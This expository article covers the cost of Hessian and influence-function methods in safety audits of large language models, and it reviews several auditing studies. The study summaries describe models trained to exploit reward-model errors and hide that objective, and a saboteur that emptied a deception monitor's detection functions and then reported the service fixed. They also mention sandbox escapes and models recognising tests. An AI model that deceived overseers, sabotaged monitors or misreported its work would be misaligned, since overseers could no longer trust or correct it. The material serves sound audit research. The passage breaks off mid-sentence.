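# Budgeting second-order analysis in safety audits of large models

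## The Hessian, influence functions and the unit of cost

A safety audit investigates whether an AI model has dangerous behaviours, hidden objectives or planted triggers, and where they came from. Auditors can prompt the model and read its answers, compare its internal activations on different inputs, or compute gradients, which measure how a small change to the model would change its errors. Second-order analysis uses second derivatives to study how the errors curve. It usually needs more resources than the other tools, and an audit has limited computing time, staff time and access to the model, so auditors need a little mathematics to decide whether it is worth using.

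### Loss, gradient and Hessian

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers inside it, its parameters. The loss is a single number for how badly the network does on some data, and training is a search for parameters that make the loss small. Take a network with only two parameters, a and b, whose average loss over the training data happens to be

L(a, b) = 50a² + ½b².

The gradient is the list of slopes, one for each parameter. Here it is (100a, b). At a = 0.1, b = 1, the gradient is (10, 1), so a small increase in a raises the loss ten times as fast as the same increase in b. At the lowest point, (0, 0), both slopes are zero.

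The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives, which measure how the slopes change as the parameters change. In the example, the slope in a grows by 100 for each unit of a, the slope in b grows by 1 for each unit of b, and moving one parameter does not change the slope in the other. The Hessian therefore has 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, written diag(100, 1). (Adding a term 3ab to the loss would put a 3 in both off-diagonal places.) The loss is shaped like a valley, with steep walls along a and a nearly flat floor along b. A step of 0.1 from the bottom raises the loss by 0.5 along a and by 0.005 along b.

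Real Hessians have many nonzero off-diagonal entries, but every Hessian has a set of perpendicular directions, its eigenvectors, along which it behaves like the simple example. The curvature along each eigenvector is the corresponding eigenvalue. The loss curves upward in that direction if the eigenvalue is positive, barely curves if it is near zero, and curves downward if it is negative.

The input Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the input, with the parameters held fixed. "Hessian" alone means the matrix over parameters. Because text consists of discrete tokens, its input Hessian uses derivatives with respect to the token embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model.

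Training data acts on a model only through its parameters, so the Hessian over parameters helps trace where a behaviour came from. A backdoor is behaviour planted in training that appears only when the input contains a trigger, so the input Hessian helps determine whether a trigger exists. Granziol (2026), in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, trained image classifiers on data that contained a small planted mark. With enough poisoned images, the leading eigenvector of the input Hessian showed the mark. The attack began to work with fewer poisoned images than were needed to make the mark visible, so a clean result does not rule out a working backdoor.

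### A matrix nobody can store

The Hessian has one entry for every pair of parameters. For a model with a billion parameters, that is 10¹⁸ entries, which take up four exabytes at four bytes each, a billion times the size of the model. The matrix is symmetric, so only half of it needs to be stored, but that is still two exabytes. Inverting it is even less practical because the work grows with the cube of the number of parameters. Here that means about 10²⁷ operations, which would take some 30,000 years on a machine that does 10¹⁵ operations a second.

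Input Hessians can be far smaller than parameter Hessians. A 32 by 32 pixel colour image has 3,072 numbers, so its input Hessian has about 9.4 million entries and fits on a laptop. But the input Hessian for a prompt of 1,000 tokens, with 4,096 numbers per token, has about 17 trillion entries.

Pearlmutter (1993), in *Fast Exact Multiplication by the Hessian*, pointed out that the Hessian is often used to multiply some vector v, and that this Hessian-vector product can be computed without storing the matrix. One way is to move the parameters a tiny distance r in the direction v, compute the gradient again, subtract the old gradient and divide by r. In the example, starting at (0.1, 1) with v = (1, 1), the gradient changes from (10, 1) to (10 + 100r, 1 + r). The difference divided by r is (100, 1), which equals diag(100, 1) times (1, 1). When r is very small, the subtraction loses precision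 because the two gradients are almost equal. Pearlmutter therefore differentiated the gradient calculation itself along v, which gives the exact product. Both methods store only a few lists as long as the parameter list.

Hessian-vector products are enough for most purposes. The Lanczos method uses them to estimate the Hessian's eigenvalues, the Hutchinson estimator to estimate its trace, and iterative solvers to approximate the inverse Hessian times a vector.

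### The gradient pass

A natural unit for all these compute requirements is the gradient pass, which is one forward and one backward run over a set of data. Unlike processor hours, the number of gradient passes does not depend on the machine used.

In theory, a Hessian-vector product takes about as much computation as two gradient passes. In a benchmark published on ICLR Blogposts, which used an image network and two transformers, the product was somewhat slower. It took two to three times as long as a gradient with compiled JAX, and four to five times as long on the transformers with PyTorch. The benchmark's overall figures are two to four times the time and two to three times the memory of a gradient. Memory may well be the tighter limit for an auditor whose hardware can barely hold the model.

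A compute estimate in gradient passes means little without the size of the data set. A pass over a hundred documents takes little compute, but a pass over the whole training set takes about as much as one epoch of training. For a language model that saw most of its data once, that is nearly as much as training it again. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) worked with models of up to 52 billion parameters at the AI company Anthropic, and even there they had enough compute to search only a fraction of the pretraining text.

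### From reweighting one example to the influence function

An auditor who finds a bad behaviour may want to know which training examples produced it. The direct experiment is to delete one example, retrain the model, and check the behaviour again, but nobody can do that for every example in a large corpus. An influence function estimates, without retraining, how the model's output would change if one training example carried slightly more or less weight.

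Statisticians developed influence functions in the 1970s and 1980s on small problems. One 1980 paper, for example, had 24 data points and 10 parameters. Koh and Liang (2017) applied them to neural networks in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*. The short derivation below uses θ for the parameters, J(θ) for the average training loss, H for the Hessian of J, and g with a subscript for the gradient on a single example.

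1. Training has reached a minimum θ*, so the slope there is zero: ∇J(θ*) = 0.
2. Give training example m a small extra weight ε. The minimum moves to θ* + Δ, where the slope of the new total is zero: ∇J(θ* + Δ) + ε∇Lₘ(θ* + Δ) = 0.
3. Because Δ is small, ∇J(θ* + Δ) is approximately ∇J(θ*) + HΔ, which is just HΔ. The gradient on example m hardly changes either, so call it gₘ.
4. That leaves HΔ + εgₘ ≈ 0, and so Δ ≈ −εH⁻¹gₘ. This is how far the parameters move.
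5. Let the query be the output under investigation, and let g_q be the gradient of the loss on it. The query loss changes by about g_q · Δ, which equals −ε(g_q · H⁻¹gₘ).

The part in brackets is the influence score:

(query gradient) × (inverse Hessian) × (training gradient).

A positive score means that extra weight on the training example lowers the loss on the query, which makes the output more likely. Some papers keep the minus sign and others drop it, so comparing two sets of scores requires checking the convention first. Deleting one of n training examples corresponds to ε = −1/n. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) derives the same formula using the implicit function theorem, which states the conditions for step 4 more carefully.

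### What the inverse Hessian does

The valley from earlier has Hessian diag(100, 1), and the query gradient is (1, 1). Training example A has gradient (10, 0) and training example B has gradient (0, 1). Gradient similarity compares them with little compute by taking the dot product of each training gradient with the query gradient, ignoring curvature. The inverse Hessian is diag(0.01, 1), so multiplying by it divides the first coordinate by 100 and leaves the second unchanged.

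| Training example | Gradient | Gradient similarity | Gradient after the inverse Hessian | Influence score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (10, 0) | 10 | (0.1, 0) | 0.1 |
| B | (0, 1) | 1 | (0, 1) | 1 |

Gradient similarity ranks A above B by a factor of ten, while the influence function ranks B above A by the same factor. Directly minimising the reweighted loss confirms the influence function's ranking. Extra weight ε on A moves the minimum to a = −0.1ε, and extra weight ε on B moves it to b = −ε.

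Both scores are valid, but they measure different effects. A single training step on A would lower the query loss ten times as much as a single step on B. But the step on A moves the parameters up the steep wall of the valley, where gradients from the rest of the training data oppose the move, so most of A's effect is gone once training settles again. The step on B moves them along the flat floor, where there is little opposition. Koh and Liang describe the inverse Hessian as measuring the "resistance" of the other training points. TracIn, a well-known attribution method that doesn't use a Hessian, takes the one-step view and sums gradient dot products over checkpoints saved during training.

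The reversal needs uneven curvature. If the curvature were the same in every direction, the two methods would rank every example alike, and computing the curvature term would be unnecessary. Whether real models have uneven curvature in the directions that matter for a given query is an empirical question. Koh and Liang give one small example where they do, a logistic regression classifier that tells handwritten 1s from 7s. Without the inverse Hessian, the formula rated every training image with the same label as the test image as helpful and every image with the other label as harmful. Many images with the same label were actually harmful, and only the full formula identified them.

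### Three assumptions and two repairs

The derivation assumes a converged model, an invertible Hessian and a small change. Large models strain all of them.

Convergence matters at step 1. Developers usually stop training before the slope reaches zero, partly to save money and partly to avoid overfitting. If the slope is not zero, further training would move the parameters even if example m were left unchanged, and a real retraining experiment mixes this movement with the one caused by changing example m.

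Step 4 requires the Hessian to be invertible. *Steering by Influence* (2026) states that in modern networks the Hessian is singular or indefinite, and the classic formula is undefined. Singular means that at least one eigenvalue is zero, and indefinite means that there are both positive and negative eigenvalues. In the toy example, changing the second eigenvalue from 1 to 0.001 raises B's score from 1 to 1,000. Changing it to −1 makes the score −1, so a helpful example looks harmful.

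Step 3 assumes that the change is small. One document among billions meets this assumption, but a few thousand poisoned documents that all push the model in the same direction may not. Attribution methods usually estimate the effect of such a group by adding up the individual scores. Koh and Liang left the effect of whole subpopulations as an open question.

Researchers deal with the bad eigenvalues in two ways, usually together. The first, damping, adds a small constant λ to the diagonal of the curvature matrix, which raises every eigenvalue by λ. The second replaces the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix, which keeps the curvature of the loss as a function of the model's outputs and drops the curvature of the outputs as a function of the parameters.

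A two-parameter model shows how the Gauss-Newton matrix differs from the full Hessian. Suppose the model's output is a × b, the target is y, and the loss is half the squared error, evaluated at a = b = 1. Every entry of the Gauss-Newton matrix is 1, so its eigenvalues are 2 and 0. The full Hessian adds the error, 1 − y, to the two off-diagonal entries. If y = 4, the error is −3 and the eigenvalues become 3 and −1, so the Hessian is indefinite. If y = 1, the error is zero and the two matrices are equal. The Gauss-Newton matrix has no negative eigenvalues as long as the loss is convex in the outputs, which is true of the cross-entropy loss of language models. It can still have zero eigenvalues, as in this example, but adding any positive damping makes it invertible.

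The damping value can decide how examples rank, so an audit that reports influence scores without it is incomplete. Adding λ to both eigenvalues of diag(100, 1) gives example A a score of 10/(100 + λ) and example B a score of 1/(1 + λ). At λ = 1, B leads by 0.5 to 0.099. At λ = 10 the two tie. At λ = 100, A leads again, by 0.05 to 0.0099, because heavy damping swamps the curvature and leaves only rescaled gradient similarity.

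Koh and Liang tested how well the repaired scores predict the results of retraining, using a small convolutional network of 2,616 parameters that had not converged after 500,000 steps. With damping of 0.01, predicted and actual changes in loss had a correlation of 0.86. Later results on neural networks were less favorable. *Importance of training data points*, a course page by Rohit and Laird (2024), describes tests across networks of different depths and widths in which the correlation with leave-one-out retraining was generally weak.

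*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) traces the gap between influence estimates and retraining to five sources, three of which account for most of it. Retraining usually starts from fresh random parameters, while the formula starts from the trained ones; damping ties the answer to those trained parameters; and the model had not converged. The straight-line approximation and solver error matter much less. On this account, a damped Gauss-Newton score is a good estimate of a narrower effect than retraining, namely how the parameters would shift to accommodate extra weight on one example if they also had to stay near their present values and keep the model's other training predictions roughly the same. Grosse and colleagues adopt that reading for large language models and leave open how well it captures what happens in training. For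 an audit, this seems tolerable when the scores are used to pick documents for a person to read, and much less so when they are the only evidence that a document caused a behaviour.

### Two ways to mark an attribution method

Training data attribution covers any method that scores training examples by their effect on a model's behaviour, whether or not it uses curvature.

The linear datamodelling score, or LDS, tests whether the scores predict the results of retraining. The tester draws many random subsets of the training data, retrains the model on each, and records the output of interest. The attribution method predicts each output by adding up its scores for the examples in the subset. LDS is the rank correlation between the predictions and the results, where 1 means the method ranked the subsets correctly and 0 means it did no better than chance. This is about the most direct test available,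 but it takes a great deal of compute. *Better Hessians Matter* (Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues, 2025) used 100 subsets and 50 random seeds for each, or 5,000 retrainings per setting. This was possible only because the networks were tiny and the data set held 1,797 images of digits, and nobody will do it with a frontier model.

Computing the AUC requires no retraining, only a set of examples already known to be bad. The AUC is the chance that a method scores a randomly chosen bad example above a randomly chosen good one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose two poisoned documents score 0.9 and 0.4, and three clean ones score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. There are six pairs of one poisoned and one clean document, and the poisoned document scores higher in five of them, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

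A high AUC can mislead when bad examples are rare. In a corpus with a million clean documents, an AUC of 0.99 means that about 10,000 of them still rank above the average poisoned document, and reviewers have to read them to reach it.

### What the curvature term costs

Gradient similarity and influence functions share most of their computation, since both use the query gradient and a gradient for every candidate training example. Influence functions also use the inverse Hessian, but as Grosse and colleagues explain, one can multiply it into the query gradient once and then take ordinary dot products with all the training gradients. This extra computation is therefore done once per query, however many training examples are scored.

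An iterative solver often needs thousands of Hessian-vector products. If it needs 5,000, each on a single example, the solve takes about as much compute as 10,000 single-example gradients. For an auditor scoring 1,000 fine-tuning examples, the curvature term then multiplies the total compute by eleven. With 10 million candidates, the same solve adds only 0.1%. Solvers for large models may need batches of examples at each step, which takes more compute. Approximations such as K-FAC and EK-FAC replace the solver with a single fit that can be reused for every query.

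The benefit of curvature is harder to pin down. Hong and colleagues found that more faithful curvature gave a higher LDS on their digit networks, with smaller gains as training neared convergence. This is encouraging for anyone who has already decided to use curvature, but it does not settle whether to use it, because they compared better and worse approximations of the Hessian and did not include gradient similarity, which uses no Hessian. An auditor with a fixed budget needs to know how much the curvature term improves on a method that takes less compute, and how much compute it adds, for a safety problem at the scale of the model under audit.

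## What safety audits of large models already do

Whether an audit should spend part of its budget on curvature depends on what its other methods can already find. Auditors today mostly question the model, read its internal activations, search its training data and watch how it behaves in use. The best evidence on these methods comes from exercises in which researchers plant a problem in a model and ask auditors who don't know what it is to find it. The planted problem is a positive control. If a method misses it, that method's clean results on other models are weak evidence that those models have no problems.

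### The 2025 auditing game

*Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise of this kind at Anthropic. Developers commonly train chatbots using a second AI, the reward model, which imitates human ratings and scores the chatbot's answers. A chatbot can learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes, and the exercise uses this weakness. The researchers invented 52 such mistakes, including that reward models give high scores to recipes containing chocolate, even omelette recipes.

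They then trained Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, in stages:

1. The model trained on synthetic blog posts, academic papers and webinar transcripts that described the 52 mistakes as real. This alone did not make it exploit them.
2. Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning then rewarded it for exploiting 47 of the 52.
3. In parallel, the researchers trained it never to admit why it behaved this way, partly by teaching it that reward models penalise such admissions.

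The finished model also exploited the five mistakes held out of the second stage, and new ones that the researchers described to it only at test time. The only link between these behaviours is the information that reward models score them highly, so the researchers concluded that the model had a general objective of getting high scores from reward models.

Four teams investigated without knowing any of this. The organisers supplied the model and a representative sample of its training data, but they restricted model or data access for some teams and gave one team no training data. After an open-ended investigation, each team received one of the 52 behaviours and had to explain its cause and list the other behaviours with the same cause. To win, a team had to identify the exploitation of reward-model errors as the cause and produce the full list.

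Three teams won. The team without training data lost.

The teams began with simple methods, such as cataloguing odd answers (chocolate in a sushi recipe, for example) and asking the model to rate its own personality. It gave itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy. They also wrote the opening words of a supposed hidden scratchpad and let the model continue, and some of the continuations mentioned avoiding any mention of reward models. Another method used sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that split a model's activations into features, many of them matching recognisable concepts. Teams used these features to link the odd behaviours to training documents about reward-model errors. The winning teams used such clues to find the few documents that explained everything. They could then read the list of 52 or ask the model about the subject.

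Four teams are too few to show that training data is indispensable. If one team had been bound to lose for some unrelated reason, there was a one in four chance that it would be the team without data. Marks and colleagues advise against drawing strong conclusions from how the teams compared, and note that a real model may have no small set of documents that explains what is wrong with it. Marks also thinks the training data's open discussion of the objective was plausibly important for every technique in the study. Given an empty prompt, the model produced text about reward-model errors 2.4% of the time, and Marks expects that this would have been about 0% if the documents had been mixed into ordinary pretraining. One reader of the post raised a related worry that much of the approach might fail for a behaviour learned during reinforcement learning, where no document describes it.

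The decisive step was finding a few explanatory documents in a large collection, which is what influence functions are meant to do. Yet none of the techniques named in the post uses second derivatives, and the documents stated the cause so plainly that a person who came across one would recognise it. Influence functions might not have ranked those documents first. For a query about chocolate in sushi, the highest scores could well have gone to fine-tuning examples with chocolate in other recipes. That would show where the habit came from but not what it had in common with the other 51 habits. Using curvature is easier to justify when the responsible documents look nothing like the behaviour they cause.

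### A harder version of the same model

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model on Llama 3.3 70B, whose weights are public. They reused the synthetic documents but replaced reinforcement learning with direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. Then they trained the model against an automated interrogator that tried to make it reveal its objective.

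The researchers ran the interrogator against the model 100 times at each stage of training. Before the last stage, the interrogator often got the model to mention the reward-model errors. After that stage, it almost never did, even when the researchers told the interrogator the secret or let it write the start of the model's answers.

Two other methods have the model write as someone other than the assistant. In one it writes the user's side of the conversation, and in the other it continues a passage that describes the assistant in the third person. With these methods, Marks and colleagues had obtained revealing text in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples, respectively. On the replication both rates fell to near zero, although the researchers had not trained against either method. The concealment that the model learned against one style of questioning had spread to others, which weakens audits that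 rely on questions alone.

Activations were more informative. The researchers took an existing sparse autoencoder, looked at the 20 features most active on the token that marks the assistant's turn, and found one that also fired where the model exploited a reward-model error by adding needless decimal places, recommending films or urging people to vote. The same feature fired on the synthetic documents. But in the original Llama model, it responds mainly to technical and scientific text, including chemistry. The researchers also already knew what they were looking for, and they did not run an auditing game, so they do not know whether the feature would have helped a team that didn't.

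The model and its data are public, so they are also a convenient positive control for second-order methods. An auditor could check whether influence scores find the synthetic documents sooner than a text search does, before using those scores on a model whose problems are unknown.

### The 2026 saboteur audit

*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a light version of the audit Anthropic runs before releasing a model can detect dangerous behaviour, which is a separate task from explaining strange behaviour.

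The researchers prepared five models, all based on a Claude Sonnet 4.5 variant with knowledge of Anthropic's internal work. Two were benign, the variant itself and a copy trained further on documents derived from Claude's constitution, which states the values Anthropic wants the model to have. To make the other three, which were saboteurs, the researchers instructed a model to sabotage Anthropic's work, recorded what it did, removed the instruction and the private reasoning, and trained on the rest. Two saboteurs were trained on records of a model told to be subtle, and the third on records of a model told to do as much damage as possible. One of the two subtle saboteurs was also trained on synthetic documents in which Claude turns against Anthropic after witnessing safety violations.

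In one test, the most destructive saboteur had to repair a crashing program that monitored AI outputs for signs of deception. It blatantly changed the detection functions to return empty lists, then reported that the service was fixed.

An automated agent called Petri probed the five models in simulated situations, producing about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 starting instructions. Bowman, who does the same work in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to sort the saboteurs from the benign models using Petri's reports and transcripts. He classified all five correctly, putting the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each benign model.

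Petri alone would have exposed only the most destructive of the three saboteurs. Its summaries of single transcripts almost always flagged the sabotage correctly, but that information was lost when it combined thousands of them. A few high scores barely change an average. If 20 transcripts score 10 for misconduct and the other 2,080 score 3, the average is 3.07. Bowman caught the two subtler saboteurs by reading the transcripts with the highest scores. An audit that budgets for scores of any kind, including influence scores, probably also needs to budget time for someone to read the top-ranked items.

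Nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide, which made the test easier in an important way. Their sabotage had also spread to some coding work unrelated to Anthropic, which gave the auditor more chances to see it. But the benign models misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models do, which made the comparison harder. Bowman still missed some evidence. When the researchers had one saboteur continue the words "The next time I'm deployed", it wrote about a plan to insert vulnerabilities and backdoors.

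This audit required no training data, gradients or activations. Those would matter for identifying which examples had taught the models to sabotage, which was outside the audit's scope.

### What a pre-release audit contains

Developers publish the results of their own audits in system cards, long technical reports released with new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, is a good example of current practice. Its alignment assessment draws on five kinds of evidence.

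- Staff use the model before release, and monitoring software checks what it does. Monitors found Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of completions.
- A training-data review looks for trouble in the training process, including reward hacking (scoring well without doing the task as intended), lying, and reasoning in which the model mentions how a grader will judge it.
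- An automated behavioural audit puts the model through simulated situations.
- White-box analyses examine its internal activations.
- Outside organisations run tests of their own. One partner saw the model exploit a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and read files outside. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity.

The behavioural audit is the broadest of these. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, an online summary of Anthropic's procedure, describes 2,300 sessions per model, based on about 1,150 handwritten scenarios. An investigator model plays the user, invents the results of tool calls, and can rewind a conversation to try a different approach. A separate judge model scores the target model on roughly 30 aspects of behaviour.

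If 2,300 sessions were independent random samples of real use and none showed a certain behaviour, we could be 95% confident that its true rate was below 0.13%. A behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 sessions would have only about a 21% chance of appearing in the sample. Real audits detect behaviour more reliably than this in the situations their scenarios are designed to provoke, but they detect a backdoor no more reliably, and probably much less reliably, if nobody has thought to include its trigger.

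The sessions also take far less compute than anything that processes the whole training set. Suppose the target model writes 20,000 tokens in each session, or 46 million in all. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives a list price of $40 per million output tokens for its November models, so the output would cost $1,840. The full bill would be several times higher, since the investigator and judge also run and each turn rereads the conversation. But a gradient pass over a trillion training tokens takes about 65,000 times as much arithmetic as generating those 46 million, given that running a model forward and backward takes roughly three times as much arithmetic per token as running it forward. Attribution over the whole corpus needs that pass, with or without curvature, while attribution over a small fine-tuning set needs far less arithmetic.

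A more serious weakness of behavioural audits is that models increasingly recognise them. For the Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 card of November 2026, Anthropic had an investigator with interpretability tools review each audit transcript, and a judge then scored how far the model internally treated the situation as a test. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) quotes the card's finding that 43% of transcripts scored 6 or more out of 10, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Claude Opus 5. At a score of 6, the activations connect the model's recognition of a test to a concrete choice it makes. cheema objects that the card gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect on behaviour. That objection seems right, and it matters for the budget because running twice as many sessions does not fix the problem if nearly half of them are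 affected in some unknown way.

These audits do not appear to include curvature analysis regularly. The contents list of the Fable 5.1 card has no entry for Hessian or influence-function analysis. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary that follows the later card closely, lists behavioural audits, white-box work and tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, but has no heading for either analysis. This is only weak evidence about what Anthropic has tried internally, because a contents list can omit a small analysis and companies do work they never publish.

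Practice differs between developers. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades companies on safety, gave Anthropic the best overall mark but ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, citing its broader set of evaluations and varied outside testing. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) presents outside testing as a way to confirm claims about critical capabilities and safeguards, or to add evidence to them.

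### What access each method needs

Behavioural tests only require querying the model, but an ordinary chat interface is often too limited for them. Auditors may need to write the start of the model's answer or sample text outside the assistant's role, and developers can withhold the controls for this from the public.

To read activations, auditors need either the model's weights or a developer willing to run the model and share its internal values. If they want to use a sparse autoencoder and no suitable one exists for the model, someone must also train one.

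Computing gradients also requires the weights, plus enough memory for the backward pass. An auditor who has gradients but no training data can still compute input Hessians. To trace a behaviour to its source, the auditor also needs the candidate training examples, and influence functions require a representative sample of the training data to estimate curvature. The sample supplied in the auditing game might be enough to estimate curvature, but no attribution method can identify a document that the developer left out.

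A text search of the training data needs neither weights nor gradients, and the developer could run it for the auditor without handing over the data. An auditor who can negotiate only one concession beyond querying the model should probably ask for this search.

### What outsiders can now obtain

Until recently, outside reviewers often worked from documents. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examines Anthropic's August 2026 assessment on behalf of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. The reviewers had only Anthropic's internal report, so they could not use any method that needs weights or data. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

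The terms have since improved. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had begun to give a METR team access similar to an employee's, and that METR would publish its risk assessments. The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings, but Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) notes that it cannot veto the reports.

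The consulting company Accenture will place evaluators inside Anthropic, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes evaluators who can observe models during training and speak directly to staff. It also acknowledges that no standards exist yet for what information the evaluators should receive or how they should report.

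Second-order analysis can require running gradients over a company's pretraining data, which permission to use its internal tools may not cover. Running them also requires a large allocation of computing time and probably an engineer who knows the training code. An evaluator who may want influence scores later should write the data access, computing time and engineering help into the agreement at the start. The agreement should also cover saved checkpoints and training data, which the developer may otherwise discard or archive.

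### Which questions leave room for curvature

The table pairs common audit questions with the least expensive method that gives a useful answer to each. Its last column lists possible uses of curvature. The table does not cover how well attribution methods perform in practice or how to divide the budget.

| Audit question | Least expensive useful method | Access needed | What curvature could add |
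|---|---|---|---|
| Does the model behave dangerously in situations we can describe? | Automated behavioural audit, with a person reading the top-scoring transcripts | Queries | Very little |
| Is the model concealing an objective? | Prefilled answers and sampling outside the assistant's role, then sparse autoencoders if these fail | Extended queries, then activations | Little directly; it may help trace a suspicious answer to training data |
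| Does the model recognise that it is under test? | Reading activations during the audit | Activations | No clear use |
| Which training documents explain a known behaviour? | Text search, then gradient or representation similarity | Training data, then weights | Influence scores may find documents that do not resemble the behaviour |
| Which examples in a small fine-tuning set are poisoned? | Reading a sample, then gradient or representation similarity | Fine-tuning data and weights | A better ranking, if uneven curvature distorts gradient similarity |
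| Would the behaviour disappear without certain documents? | Repeating a small fine-tuning run without them | Training data and the ability to train | A shortlist of documents to remove |
| Does the model contain a backdoor, when no training data is available? | Behavioural tests with suspected triggers | Queries | Input Hessians may reveal a trigger nobody guessed |

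## Measuring curvature and reading the result

A loss-landscape probe measures how the loss curves around a model's trained parameters. It produces a number or a spectrum for the whole model or for one layer, whereas an influence function scores training examples. These probes are now practical on models with tens of billions of parameters, but it is much harder to say what their results mean for safety.

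### Choices before the run

The auditor first has to choose the data. The Hessian describes the loss on a particular set of examples, so the same model has a different Hessian on encyclopedia articles, on refusals of harmful requests and on harmful answers. A Hessian computed on web text is mostly irrelevant to a question about refusals.

The data set may not need to be large. *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* (Granziol and Juarev, 2026) found that using 30 times as much data hardly changed the Hessian spectrum of Pythia-160M, a small language model. But the text was similar to the model's training data, and a rare behaviour might need a larger or more carefully chosen sample.

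The next choice is which quantity to measure. Sharpness, the largest eigenvalue, is the curvature in the most curved direction. The trace is the total curvature, and it equals both the sum of the diagonal entries and the sum of the eigenvalues. The spectrum shows how the eigenvalues are distributed, and the diagonal gives one curvature value per parameter.

Moving the parameters in a random direction and plotting the loss is a poor substitute for any of these. The average curvature along a random direction is the Hessian's trace divided by the number of parameters. If a model with a billion parameters has one eigenvalue of 100 and the rest are zero, that average is 0.0000001, and the plot looks flat. *Curvature-Aligned Probing for Local Loss-Landscape Stabilization* (Kiselev and Grabovoy, 2026) studies how the loss surface changes when one training example is added. On a small transformer,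 measuring the change only along the few directions of highest curvature gave almost exactly the same signal as measuring it along all directions. But finding those few directions takes many Hessian-vector products.

The remaining choices are the estimator and the settings that control its precision: the number of random vectors, the number format and, when Hessian-vector products are computed from differences between gradients, the step size.

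### Estimating the trace with random signs

The Hutchinson estimator approximates the trace of a matrix that is too large to store. It starts with a vector z whose entries are +1 or −1, each chosen by a fair coin flip. It then computes the Hessian-vector product Hz and takes its dot product with z, which equals the sum of Hᵢⱼzᵢzⱼ over all pairs i and j.

The factor zᵢzⱼ is always 1 when i = j, so every diagonal entry counts in full. When i and j differ, it is equally likely to be +1 or −1, so the contributions of the off-diagonal entries average to zero. The average over many random vectors, or probes, therefore approaches the trace.

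The off-diagonal entries still add noise to each probe. Because H is symmetric, each pair appears twice, and the noise is 2Hᵢⱼzᵢzⱼ summed over pairs with i < j. Each term has variance 4Hᵢⱼ², and the terms for different pairs are uncorrelated, so

variance of one probe = 4 × (sum of Hᵢⱼ² over pairs with i < j).

The matrix [[2, 1], [1, 3]] has trace 5. The probe (1, 1) gives Hz = (3, 4) and an estimate of 7. The probe (1, −1) gives Hz = (1, −2) and an estimate of 3. Reversing both signs of a probe doesn't change the estimate, so every probe gives 7 or 3. The only off-diagonal pair has the value 1, so the variance is 4 and the standard deviation is 2, the distance from 5 to either estimate.

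Averaging n independent probes divides the standard deviation by √n. If one probe has a standard deviation of 2, four probes reduce it to 1 and 16 probes reduce it to 0.5, so halving the error takes four times as many probes. Each probe needs one Hessian-vector product, or about two gradient passes.

The same products also estimate the diagonal if we keep the entries of z times Hz separate instead of adding them up. The two probes above give (3, 4) and (1, 2), which average to (2, 3), the true diagonal.

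The trace can be near zero even where the loss is sharply curved, because positive and negative eigenvalues cancel. The matrix [[0, 100], [100, 0]], for example, has eigenvalues 100 and −100 and a trace of zero. Single probes return 200 or −200, so an auditor will notice the problem in the individual results but may miss it in the average. The squared length of Hz is a useful check that needs no further passes. Its average is the sum of the squared eigenvalues, here 20,000, and squares cannot cancel.

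### Estimating the spectrum with the Lanczos method

The Lanczos method builds a small matrix whose eigenvalues approximate those of the Hessian. It works as follows.

1. Draw a random vector and scale it to length 1. Call it q₁.
2. Compute the Hessian-vector product Hq₁.
3. Take the dot product of q₁ and Hq₁. This number, α₁, is the curvature along q₁.
4. Subtract α₁q₁ from Hq₁. The length of what remains is β₁, and dividing the remainder by β₁ gives the next vector, q₂, which is perpendicular to q₁.
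5. Repeat with q₂ and so on, each time also subtracting the part that lies along the previous vector.
6. After m steps, write the α values on the diagonal of an m by m matrix and the β values beside them. A laptop can compute its eigenvalues.

Starting from (1, 1)/√2 on the matrix [[2, 1], [1, 3]], the method gives α₁ = 3.5, β₁ = 0.5 and α₂ = 1.5. These form the small matrix [[3.5, 0.5], [0.5, 1.5]], which has the same eigenvalues as the original, 3.618 and 1.382. Two steps are enough for a 2×2 matrix. On a large matrix, the method usually finds the most extreme eigenvalues first, because each product with H stretches the vector most along the directions with the largest eigenvalues.

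One starting vector is often enough to estimate the largest eigenvalue, but estimating the distribution of eigenvalues takes several. Each eigenvalue of the small matrix gets a weight, the square of the first entry of its eigenvector. In the example, the weights are 0.947 for 3.618 and 0.053 for 1.382, so this run alone would give the false impression that almost all the eigenvalues are large. Starting from (1, −1)/√2 reverses the weights, and averaging the two runs gives the correct weight of 0.5 for each eigenvalue.

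The total cost is

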